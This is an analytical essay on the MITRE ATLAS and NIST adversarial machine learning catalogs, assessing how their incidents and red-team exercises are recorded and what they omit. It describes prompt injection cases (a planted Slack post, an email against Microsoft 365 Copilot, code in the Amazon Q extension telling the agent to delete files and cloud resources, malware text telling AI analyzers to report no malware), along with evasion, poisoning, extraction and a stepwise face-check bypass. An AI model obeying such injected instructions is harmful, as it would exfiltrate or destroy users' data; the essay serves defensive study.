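# Where adversarial machine learning catalog entries come from and what they leave out

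## The two public catalogs and how an entry gets into them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Two public catalogs list the attacks. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, publishes the other, NIST AI 100-2. The two catalogs have quite different criteria for including an attack, and those criteria shape what each contains.

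### Four kinds of attack

Four kinds of attack recur in both catalogs. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the first catalog, contains a clear example of each.

In evasion, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that appending a certain string of text to a malicious file got the file past Cylance's antivirus product.

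Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with training data or a model so that the model learns what the attacker wants. A famous example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan sent it abusive messages until it produced them too, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a replica on the answers. In 2020, a group at Berkeley copied commercial translation services this way and came close to their quality. The group then used the replica to prepare an evasion attack, finding inputs that made Google Translate and Systran drop sentences or flip words.

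In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. In 2024 the firm PromptArmor posted such text in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack. When a user later asked Slack's AI assistant a question, the assistant retrieved the post and offered a link that would send a secret key out of the user's private channel.

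### Why a defense red team might want a list

A red team attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses, and a defense red team does this for a military or its suppliers. Its target might be a drone's object detector or a program that sorts intelligence reports. The team may have only a few weeks and more conceivable attacks than it can try. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed machine learning research at MITRE when the catalog began, argued in an interview with MITRE that red teams need to work with real threats, because people who try to imagine every possible weakness will "never get anywhere". A catalog shortens the list of attacks to consider. It names the methods, describes how earlier attackers proceeded, and gives some indication of how good the evidence is. MITRE (2023) lists internal red teaming as one use of ATLAS, and the ATLAS team has added some of the techniques to CALDERA, MITRE's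 tool for imitating an attacker on a network. However, a defense team that takes its list from attacks on commercial products may also adopt priorities suited to those products.

### ATLAS and its debt to ATT&CK

ATLAS started in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released with contributions from eleven other organizations, including IBM, Nvidia, Bosch and Airbus. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) justified the project with a survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. The intended readers were security analysts, who watch an organization's networks for intruders. They already knew ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks, so the founders copied its layout.

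MITRE's original project page lists only seven case studies, one of them a placeholder for MITRE's own experiment. Two others came from testing at Microsoft and Bosch, and a third was Tay, a Microsoft product. The founders wrote that they and their colleagues had vetted the initial attacks as effective against production systems. I see no reason to doubt this in most cases, but they plainly began with the cases already available to them.

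The new name came with version 2.0 in spring 2021. Cardiff University, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and several others joined the effort at that time, according to Eidson in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. The public website followed in June. The team imported 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK, according to MITRE's release notes for that launch, *June 2021* (2021).

In this vocabulary, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack. A technique is a named and numbered way of achieving it, and sub-techniques are narrower variants. A case study describes one attack step by step and links each step to techniques. For example, an attacker might read the target organization's published papers (AML.T0000, Search Open Technical Databases), use them to build a stand-in for its model (AML.T0005, Create Proxy AI Model) and prepare deceptive inputs against the stand-in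 (AML.T0043, Craft Adversarial Data). Some techniques, like the first one here, don't require interacting with a model.

The July 2026 edition again has sixteen tactics, in a sequence that runs from reconnaissance to impact. Only AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging lack a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other fourteen include gaining a foothold, escalating privileges, moving laterally through a network and extracting data. Because the template comes from network intrusion, it suits a break-in to a company's computers better than an attack such as repainting a vehicle to fool a camera, which would leave most of the tactics unused. The scheme does include the physical world, since MITRE's definition of AI Model Access extends to the surroundings in which a system collects its data, and its definition of Initial Access mentions sensor platforms.

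MITRE accepts entries in ATLAS that it would refuse in ATT&CK. MITRE's *Contribute*, the page for would-be contributors to ATT&CK, rules out hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and anything that only red teams have done. ATLAS accepts attacks by red teams and security researchers, and would lose most of its case studies under ATT&CK's rule. An older project description, MITRE's *ATLAS*, names "the state of the possible from academic research" as a third basis for entries. The two catalogs are also getting closer in subject, since ATT&CK's October 2026 release, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), includes new techniques focused on AI.

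### One submission, from contributor to record

The security company Trend Micro searched for container registries exposed to the internet. These registries store the packaged software that an organization's servers fetch. It found more than 8,000, about 70% of which let outsiders write to them as well as read them. Some of the packages contained AI models, which an intruder could have replaced with tampered versions. Trend Micro submitted the finding to ATLAS as a case study.

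The ATLAS team had set out a route for such submissions in MITRE's *March 2022* (2022), another set of release notes. The contributor fills in a form on the website, downloads the structured file it generates, and emails the file to MITRE. The team reviews it and replies with feedback. The website also checks uploaded files against a schema, which specifies the fields a record must have, according to the project's technical readme, which survives in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*. Scripts then generate the published data file from the project's source records. More recently, Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported new workflows that let outsiders propose techniques and countermeasures too.

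Trend Micro's case became AML.CS0028, "AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack", created on 22 April 2025. The record lists the actor (Trend Micro's cloud research team), the target (private container registries) and the date of the work (September 2023). Three of its four references link to Trend Micro's website. Trend Micro wrote that the case rested on a "real-world data poisoning attack", whereas MITRE classed it as an exercise and described what adversaries could do with access to the registries. MITRE's wording fits the record better, because the record describes exposed registries but no poisoning of a victim's model.

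The 2022 notes also ask contributors to consider three things before they write:

- The attack should exploit a weakness that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine learning system.
- The target should be a production or commercial system, whether a cloud service or a model inside a device.
- The contributor should have permission to share the information and should practice responsible disclosure, which normally means warning the owner of the system first.

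MITRE seems to interpret the second condition generously. In AML.CS0037, the security firm Zenity built a customer service agent on a commercial Microsoft platform, modeled it on one at the consultancy McKinsey, and then attacked it. Permission is probably the harder condition for anyone who has broken a military system under contract, since they will seldom be the ones who decide whether to publish.

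Not all case studies come from outside submissions. For the release described in MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), project staff selected new case studies from real attacks and realistic red team exercises. MITRE also runs a protected channel in which trusted members exchange anonymized incident reports. The published records list the actor and, for incidents, usually the reporter, but they have no field for who proposed the case, so readers often cannot tell how it was added.

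Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organizations for contributing to the project behind the recent expansion of ATLAS. Five are banks, several others sell security software or technology services, and one, Booz Allen Hamilton, is a large contractor to the US military. The list includes no armed services.

### Incident, exercise and the three maturity labels

ATLAS grades its evidence in two easily confused places. One is the type given to each case study, either incident or exercise. In an incident, someone attacks a system in use to cause harm or for gain. In an exercise, researchers or a red team attack a system to show that the attack works.

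MITRE's own use of the words mostly follows that line. AML.CS0006 concerns Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition to the police. An outside researcher registered an account on its misconfigured code repository and found production credentials and 70,000 video samples. MITRE files this as an incident, although it names the actors as researchers at the security firm spiderSilk. An attack also doesn't have to succeed to be filed as an incident. AML.CS0032, another incident, describes phishing websites with doctored brand logos that got past one image model in a commercial detector, but the detector's other components flagged them.

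Techniques have a separate grade, the maturity label, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. The definitions appear in MITRE's *Updates* (2025):

- **Feasible:** someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown it to be effective on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

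A maturity label applies to a technique as a whole, not to a particular target. A technique may be labeled "realized" because of an attack on a chatbot, which would tell a team testing radar software very little about radar. A technique's variants can also have different labels. In the July 2026 data, Acquire Public AI Artifacts is realized, while its sub-technique for acquiring datasets is only demonstrated. The ATLAS website now lets users filter the matrix by maturity, and Cunningham and Dotter recommend using this filter to set priorities. A defense team that kept only the realized techniques would be selecting for publicly known attacks, mostly on civilian systems.

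### NIST AI 100-2

NIST's catalog is a taxonomy of attacks more than a collection of cases. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by five criteria: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge.

One example in their introduction is an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a car's vision model reads it as a speed limit sign. The system is predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, rather than generative AI, which produces text or images. The attack happens at deployment, after training. Its goal is an integrity violation, meaning a wrong output. The attacker can change an object in front of the camera but cannot reach the training data. The attacker may know the model's internals (a white-box attack)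 or may have to learn from its responses alone (a black-box attack).

The resulting categories have their own identifiers, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion. One category can fall under several goals. For generative systems, prompt injection (NISTAML.018) appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Unlike ATLAS case studies, these entries do not record events with a date and a victim.

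The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has no submission form. They say they based it on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts in adversarial machine learning, and their own research. They also credit readers who commented on a draft and suggested references. An attack therefore gets in if researchers have written about it or an expert brings it up, and the six authors judge that it belongs. The bibliography lists well over 300 works. The authors describe the taxonomy and its definitions as "not intended to be exhaustive" and as a starting point for concepts that have emerged in the literature.

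The two catalogs are not wholly independent. Hyrum Anderson, one of the NIST document's six authors, was among Microsoft's contributors to the 2020 Threat Matrix. Their subject matter also overlaps. ATLAS has feasible techniques that rest on research alone, and several of its exercises began as academic papers, while the NIST document has short sections on real-world evasion and poisoning.

ATLAS records what attackers or testers did, while NIST organizes what the literature has shown to be possible. The Berkeley translation attack is AML.CS0005 in ATLAS, with a date, a named research group and three named services. In NIST's scheme, the same attack falls under model extraction, NISTAML.031, a category that would exist even if no one had ever copied a translation service. An attack may be missing from ATLAS because nobody with permission to describe it has come forward. If it is missing from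 NIST's index, there may be no open paper on it, or there may be many in a field that NIST did not count as adversarial machine learning.

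## Case reports of attacks by real offenders

In the data file for ATLAS release 2026.07, MITRE labels 50 of the 68 case studies as exercises and 18 as incidents. Each case study counts once, even if it covers several victims. Ten of the 33 case studies that MITRE had published by September 2025 are incidents, as are eight of the 35 added since. These totals will soon be out of date because MITRE (2026) now releases ATLAS monthly.

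### The eighteen incidents

MITRE doesn't sort its cases by kind of target, so any grouping takes some judgment. A rough one looks like this:

| Target | Incidents | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and hosted models | 5 | Tay; stolen access to cloud-hosted models; OpenAI's Assistants interface; Anthropic's Claude; Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service |
| AI software, infrastructure and agent tools | 5 | PyTorch; Ray; Hugging Face; Amazon Q; a counterfeit Postmark email tool |
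| Identity checks | 3 | A Shanghai tax office; ID.me; services targeted by the deepfake tool ProKYC |
| Security detectors | 3 | VirusTotal; a commercial phishing detector; AI tools that analyze malware |
| A face-search company's code store | 1 | Clearview AI |
| A country's security and defense sector | 1 | Ukraine |

Some of these cases are weaker examples than the label suggests. The Clearview intruders were security researchers, so a stricter count would give 17. The ProKYC record describes a tool on sale to criminals and how a buyer could use it, but names no victim. In another case, the security firm Check Point found a malware prototype containing a hidden message telling AI analysis tools to report no malware. The message failed on the models Check Point tried.

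MITRE itself is also inconsistent about what it calls an incident. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, wrote of "incidents" involving OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own devices. The data file labels all four of its OpenClaw case studies as exercises. Anyone who followed the announcement's wording would count 22 incidents.

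In eight of the 18 cases, the offenders broke into computers that happened to run AI, hid malware in AI software, or used a model as a tool against someone else. None of them tried to mislead or copy a model. For example, intruders took over clusters running Ray, a framework for large AI workloads, through an interface that required no login, which let them use the victims' computing power and steal data. A defense team should test for such attacks, but ATT&CK and ordinary network security already cover much of this ground.

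Security companies reported eight of the incidents, and the maker or operator of the attacked system reported six. Another three reports came from elsewhere, including Ukraine's computer emergency response team, and the Clearview record names no reporter. Six records cite only one reference, and in five of those it is the reporter's own publication. In one of these five, Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic was well placed to see the traffic, but it competes with the companies it accused.

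Only the Ukrainian case has a military target. In July 2025, Ukrainian authorities reported malware that they attributed to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state. The attackers sent it from a compromised government email account, in an archive disguised as a PDF. Once running, the malware sent plain-language requests to a language model and received commands for searching the infected computer. The attackers used AI as a tool, and the record describes no attack on a Ukrainian model. ATLAS therefore contains no incident in which someone attacked a military AI system, and the 50 exercises include no named military target either.

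### Two frauds against face checks

The cases with the clearest gain for the offender involve face recognition. ID.me is an American company that verifies people's identities for government agencies, partly by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document. In the second half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check, a figure that Vassilev and colleagues cite in the NIST catalog. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented images and videos of someone else to try to claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

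The number shows that many people thought the attack worth trying, but it covers only the attempts that ID.me caught. Estimating how often the attack worked would also require the number of attempts ID.me missed, and estimating how common fraud was would require the number of honest users who went through the same check.

ATLAS has a separate ID.me case about a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He collected the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of real people, and obtained fake driver's licenses that combined their details with photos of himself in various wigs. He then took a selfie in the matching wig for each application. California approved dozens of the claims, and he withdrew at least $3.4 million from cash machines.

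The state's Employment Development Department and ID.me eventually spotted the fraud and reported it to federal authorities. MITRE credits ID.me's internal investigation with reporting the incident. In May 2023 he received six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. Prosecutors announced both the indictment and the sentence, and the criminal case makes this one of the best documented incidents in ATLAS.

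The man may not have fooled a face recognition model. The license and the selfie showed the same person, so a face matcher that paired them was correct. The automated check failed because it accepted a forged license. ATLAS still records the case under its technique for evading an AI model, which is reasonable if "the model" means the whole automated check. A red team would be wrong to treat the case as evidence about face matching alone.

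The Chinese tax fraud did target the face check. Starting in 2018, two people set up a shell company and used a Shanghai tax system to send invoices to supposed clients. To do this they needed accounts in other people's names, and the tax office used face recognition to verify account holders. The steps in MITRE's record are quite specific:

1. They bought identity details and high-definition face photos on an online black market, and registered accounts with them.
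2. They bought cheap customized phones and installed a modified version of Android with a virtual camera app, which passes a chosen video to other apps as though it came from the phone's camera.
3. They used software to turn the still photos into videos in which the faces blinked and moved.
4. They played the videos through the virtual camera, passed the check, and issued the invoices.

The pair replaced the camera's input entirely and supplied the movements that a system looks for when deciding whether a live person is present. No step required knowing how the recognition model worked. The scheme brought in about $77 million, but it also relied on fake invoices and a fake company, so that sum is a poor measure of what evading the face check alone was worth.

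MITRE names a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, as the reporter and cites only a Wall Street Journal article. The record contains most of what a team would need to repeat the attack but almost nothing that would help detect one. It has no account of how anyone discovered the fraud.

### Tay and VirusTotal as evidence of poisoning

Real poisoning attacks are rarer in the record, and the two best-known examples are both hard to interpret.

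The people who attacked Tay wanted to deface it. The chatbot's "repeat after me" command made this easy, because it had Tay echo whatever a user typed. According to MITRE, the abuse also skewed Tay's training data until the chatbot used offensive language with users who had done nothing to provoke it. The results appeared on Twitter, so nobody needed to investigate to discover the attack. Microsoft apologized and published its own account of what had gone wrong.

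Repeating a message on command requires no learning, so only the unprompted messages are evidence of poisoning, and the ATLAS record doesn't indicate how many there were. Tay does show that a crowd without technical skill can wreck a system that learns from strangers in public. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, likewise describe the attackers as regular people looking for flaws. The case is much weaker evidence for the threat of someone secretly placing a few harmful examples in a large training set.

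People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, a service that scans them with many antivirus products. Security companies also use the uploads. In 2020, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They traced the rise to many uploads within a short period. The files all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74 and 98 percent similar. McAfee concluded that someone had run one sample through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce many variants.

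Most of the variants wouldn't run. Several antivirus vendors still began to classify them as the ransomware, and MITRE concludes that they poisoned the data used to train models to recognize that family. The uploads seem well established, but the attacker's intent and the effect on the models are less certain. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and gives no motive. Someone may have wanted to corrupt the vendors' models, or may only have been testing which products would detect metame's output. MITRE also reports no measurements of any model before and after the uploads, so there is no way to tell whether detection got worse.

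This is the only one of the 18 incidents for which MITRE cites no outside reference. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a real-world poisoning attack and cite ATLAS as their source, so both catalogs' accounts come from a single McAfee report.

### The Amazon Q extension

A more recent incident involves an AI agent, a model that can run commands as well as answer questions. Programmers can use Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. On July 13, 2025, someone with the username lkmanka58 used an access token with overly broad permissions to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon shipped the code in a new version four days later.

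The added code would have started Amazon Q on the user's computer, given it permission to use every tool without asking, and instructed it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The immediate aim was plainly destruction, but MITRE's record does not include a motive. Amazon acknowledged the problem on July 23, and by July 25 it had withdrawn the affected version and released a clean one. Amazon said in its security bulletin that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer had suffered damage.

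The evidence for the attempt is unusually good. MITRE's record links to the malicious change itself, so outsiders can read what the attacker wrote without relying on Amazon's description. The incident shows that an attacker could get a hostile prompt through a large company's release process. Outsiders can't tell whether the agent would have followed the prompt, because the prompt never reached a working agent on a customer's machine. A red team would have to test that in a sandbox.

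### Phishing pages in a detector's logs

Unlike the other reports, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) starts from a defined sample. It studies a commercial product that uses images of web pages to find phishing sites, which imitate a familiar brand to steal passwords. The product combines several image classifiers, including one that judges whether the page resembles a known brand and another that looks for a login form. Their combined score determines whether the product blocks the page, and human analysts examine the pages on which the product is uncertain.

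According to Vassilev and colleagues' summary of the study, the researchers found that 100 of 4,600 uncertain pages seemed to have been altered to mislead the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images. The researchers saw no sign of optimization, the standard method in academic work, in which an attacker calculates the most effective change to an input. This typically uses the model's gradients, which indicate how its output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. The paper's title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", refers to this difference between academic and real attacks.

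The attackers are unknown, and MITRE names the Norton Research Group, part of a large security company, as the reporter. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* was released with screenshots of all 100 phishing pages, so others can check its analysis. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reuses the collection and reprints the most detailed breakdown, which shows that attackers changed the style of the impersonated company's name on 25 pages and stretched the logo on 11.

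The ratio of 100 to 4,600, about 2%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of phishing pages that are adversarial, because the sample excludes pages that the detector confidently blocked or confidently let through. A perfect evasion would be in the second group, where no analyst would have seen it. The classification also depends on people inferring intent from how a page looks. A stretched logo might be a deliberate trick or just careless work. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* acknowledges that neither its own authors nor Apruzzese and colleagues could readily verify the attackers' strategy.

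The accounts also differ on how well the pages worked. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* describes them as bypassing the commercial detector, while MITRE says they beat only one of the detector's models. MITRE's version is more precise, which matters for testing because an attack that defeats one model may achieve little against a product that contains several.

The same selection affects the finding about gradients. An optimized change can be too small for a person to notice, and a successful one would keep a page out of the uncertain pile, so the study would have found crude tricks more easily than sophisticated ones. I think its main conclusion is still probably right for phishing, because crude tricks take little effort and other evidence supports it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) examined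 a different set of real phishing pages that detectors had missed, and also found attackers using fairly simple methods. On one page, the attacker had replaced Facebook's lowercase logo with capitals in another font.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports a similar lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system, citing work led by Apruzzese. It gives two practical reasons: outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients, and the systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. Both reasons depend on the attacker being unable to obtain the model, which is more likely when the model is on a company's server than when it is on a drone that can crash in enemy territory.

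### How the attacks came to light

A single well-documented case can prove that an attack is possible, and the two face-check frauds prove that one can make money. But such cases can't show how often attacks happen, however many there are. The 18 incidents span about a decade, and one record may cover a malware prototype that didn't work while another covers 16 million queries. Five incidents targeted chatbots and hosted models and three targeted identity checks, but that doesn't mean chatbots are more likely to be attacked, because nobody knows how many systems of each kind were exposed or how many attacks on them went unreported.

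The attacks in these cases also left evidence that people could see. Tay's messages were public, the unemployment fraud left false claims that two organizations could investigate, and the VirusTotal uploads arrived in a conspicuous burst. Less noticeable attacks can last much longer. Intruders had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months when the security firm Oligo discovered them. In another incident, attackers who used OpenAI's service to pass commands to their malware had been inside the victim's network for several months before Microsoft investigated. Those attackers left traces on computers, but someone who only causes a model to make a few more mistakes may leave none, especially if the mistakes resemble its ordinary errors.

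This favors fraud and public abuse, where a victim loses money or sees the damage. If a military classifier overlooks a camouflaged truck, the operators may never learn that the truck was there. Even without secrecy, attacks of this kind would be less likely to become case reports, so the absence of military AI targets among the 18 incidents is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

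## Demonstrations by security companies and red teams

Exercises outnumber incidents in ATLAS by almost three to one. The main reason is probably that security companies usually want people to hear when they fool a model, while offenders usually want to keep their methods secret. Exercises are also easier to write up, because the testers know every step they took.

In six of the exercises, employees tested their own company's products or a close stand-in. Palo Alto Networks, a network security company, studied detectors for the machine-generated domain names that infected computers use to find their controllers. Inserting one extra string into each name cut detection from above 70% to below 25% for 16 malware families. Outsiders carried out the other exercises. By a rough count of MITRE's data, about half of all the exercises involve prompt injection, often against widely used assistants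 such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini. Five of them come from a single security blog, Embrace the Red.

### Game text that got malware past Cylance

Cylance, a BlackBerry company, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, two executives of the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber, analyzed it in 2019, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They had access to the product itself. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), published by their firm, describes their method, and in it they acknowledge that they were not AI experts.

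The researchers switched on detailed logging and found that the software logged a score for each file, from -1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. They then reverse-engineered the code and wrote a small program that called Cylance's scoring function, so they could test any file. The model used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on the text strings inside the file.

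Cylance had also added a list of exceptions for a few dozen families of programs, including the online game Rocket League, apparently to correct the model's mistakes. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the main model to favor the game too. They bought the game, copied the text out of its program file, and appended it to Mimikatz, a hacking tool. Mimikatz's score rose from -852 to 999.

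The trick worked on the ten most common kinds of malware in May 2019. In a larger sample of 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed as harmless after the researchers added the strings several times. They also ran modified malware on machines protected by Cylance to check that no other defense stopped it.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the flaw but denied that the bypass was universal, saying it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which publicizes software flaws, reports a 50% success rate in the company's internal tests. Even the vendor's figure is high for an attack that consists of pasting text onto a file.

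Skylight Cyber's attack exploited a bias in the main model, but MITRE's ATLAS entry misleadingly attributes its success to a second model that overrode the main one. Skylight Cyber considered imitating a program on the exception list, decided this was unlikely to work, and used the list only to choose which game to try. A red team that relied on the ATLAS entry could spend its time on the wrong component.

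### A copy of Proofpoint's scoring model

Proofpoint's email filtering product wrote scores into message headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security, used these scores to build a substitute for Proofpoint's model without having the original.

In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) sent many emails through Proofpoint's email system and collected a score from 1 to 999 that was higher for safer messages. They then trained a neural network to predict the score from the words in an email. They used this substitute model to find words that raised the score, such as "calculation", "asset" and "tyson", and words that lowered it, such as "software", "99" and "unsub". With these findings, they wrote malicious emails that got good scores from the real system. They released the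 code and the scored data.

It's less clear how much a good score helped an email get through. MITRE says the researchers bypassed the live system. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) objects that they had modeled an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam or at all to detect malware. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated in real time. Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity low, at 3.7 out of 10, but accepted that every version of the product was affected. It also advised customers to prevent bounce messages for email sent to nonexistent addresses, because these could carry the scores back to an outsider.

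Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but MITRE doesn't report how many malicious emails the researchers sent or how many reached an inbox, so the company's objection can't be settled from MITRE's record. The exercise is good evidence that outsiders can use leaked scores to copy part of a filter, but much weaker evidence that they can use the copy to get harmful mail delivered.

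### MITRE's printed pattern

The exercise closest to a military problem is one that MITRE ran itself. In 2020, its AI red team tried to make a commercial face identification service give a wrong answer of the team's choosing. The team had a valid account, so it could send queries and read the answers. The record describes four main steps after that:

1. The team queried the service to find out which people it could identify.
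2. It trained a substitute model on openly available data.
3. It calculated a visual pattern that would fool the substitute. For this it used expectation over transformation, a method that Vassilev and colleagues describe as making an altered input survive real-world changes such as a different viewing angle.
4. It printed the pattern and placed it in the physical surroundings of the system.

The service then made the intended mistake. This is a substantial result because a pattern calculated on one model still worked after it was printed, captured by a camera and used against a different model. But MITRE doesn't name the service or say how many attempts the team made, how far the pattern was from the camera, or how often it worked. The record also has no references. MITRE had no face recognition product to promote, but it carried out the attack, wrote the account and runs the catalog where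 it appears, so readers have only MITRE's account to rely on.

Only two of the 50 exercises appear, from their descriptions, to have put an object in front of a camera. One is a test of phone apps by academics and Microsoft researchers. A team testing whether a printed pattern on a truck would fool a drone could borrow MITRE's sequence of steps but would have to produce all the measurements itself.

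### Two submissions from companies with something to sell

iProov sells face verification technology. Its red team attacked an unnamed mobile service that checks customers' faces, and MITRE added the case to ATLAS in November 2025. The team used software that swapped a face in live video, then sent the result to a virtual camera app on an Android phone. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains that the fake video entered the system before any check for a live person. According to iProov, the technique can work even on phones without unlocked administrator access.

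MITRE gives no success rate or references here either. The Shanghai tax fraudsters had already used the same basic method, a virtual camera, though with animated photos instead of live face swaps. The fraud is therefore the best evidence that someone would choose this attack, and the exercise mainly shows that the method has become more convenient.

iProov used the publication to argue that buyers should demand explicit tests against camera injection, and it pointed to a European standard for them. That is sensible advice after the Shanghai case. It's also advice that could help a company sell its own defenses against the same attack.

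Trend Micro promoted its case study of exposed container registries more openly. It called the contribution "rare and highly impactful", noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020, and advertised its AI-powered security platform in the same announcement. Its researchers found the registries using only search tools and the access that the owners had left open, and counted 1,453 AI models inside.

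The date of the count is uncertain. Trend Micro says the 8,000 registries were twice the number observed in 2023, but MITRE dates the case to September 2023. The uncertainty hardly affects the warning that outsiders could tamper with models, but it would matter to anyone using the figures to estimate a trend.

### What a staged attack can establish

Like a well-documented incident, a successful exercise proves that an attack is possible. A detailed account can also show how little the attack requires. In Skylight's account, the researchers needed the antivirus software, a video game and some skill in reverse engineering.

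Exercises are much less informative about what an enemy will do. Testers typically start with a model and look for a way to fool it, while attackers start with a goal and may reach it sooner with a stolen password or a forged license. The number of exercises is also an even worse guide to how often attacks happen than the number of incidents is. If Embrace the Red published another successful prompt injection, ATLAS might gain a case study even if criminals were doing nothing different.

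Vassilev and colleagues describe the Cylance and Proofpoint cases and two by Palo Alto Networks, then say these demonstrations "did not result in attacks in the wild". They cite no source for this claim, which would be hard to establish because a successful evasion could easily have gone unnoticed.

Criminals were using a similar trick within months. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) describes two well-known malware families that carried snippets of news articles. Vitali Kremez, a researcher at SentinelLab, said the added "goodware" strings were meant to get past machine-learning engines. SC Magazine's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs* reports that the criminals later switched to coronavirus stories. It adds that such padding was not new and that nobody knew how well it worked.

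There is no sign that the criminals got the idea from Skylight. The NIST remark may well be right if it means that no known attack was based on the four demonstrations. But a red team would be wrong to conclude from it that real attackers had no interest in this kind of evasion.

### Publicity and convenient targets

Skylight Cyber said it picked Cylance because the product was publicly available, which made the research possible, and because the vendor was widely regarded as a leader, which drew attention to the work. Ashkenazy told reporters that the attack was a "world-first", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'*. The firm published without warning Cylance first. Loeb (2019) criticized that choice in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* and asked how much credibility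 the firm had lost in exchange for the attention.

A result can be true even if the people reporting it want publicity. Although Cylance had strong reasons to deny the flaw, the company confirmed it and released a fix. I put a lot of weight on confirmation from the affected vendor. Proofpoint's reply provides some, but the MITRE and iProov records don't identify a vendor who could respond.

I'm more worried about the results that companies don't publicize. A company that spends a month failing to fool a product has little to announce, and ATLAS has no exercise in which the target withstood the attack. A red team therefore can't use the catalog to learn which attacks usually fail. Researchers also tend to choose targets they can easily get. They can subscribe to ChatGPT or install an antivirus product, but they can't buy a military target recognition system, and a contractor that found a flaw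 in one would probably struggle to use it in advertising. ATLAS has no exercises on such systems, which we would expect whether they were robust or fragile.

### Warning defenders before harm occurs

The best defense of staged attacks is that they can expose a flaw before a real attacker exploits it. Cylance learned of its flaw on July 18, 2019, and had a patch three days later. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, then issued an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), directing users and administrators to the details. The CERT Coordination Center warned that the researchers' method would probably reveal weaknesses in other security products that use machine learning, and advised developers to test their products with published attack tools.

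EchoLeak is a more recent and even better example of early warning. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a company's private data, even if the recipient never opened the message. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and MITRE notes that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The argument for early warning is even stronger for military systems, since the first real attack might come in battle.

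Early warnings have drawbacks, though. Skylight's announcement reached criminals as soon as it reached Cylance. Skylight published the list of strings in September, even though it said the home edition was still vulnerable. CERT also expected the patched model to remain open to many similar attacks, so fixing one demonstrated attack may do little to prevent others.

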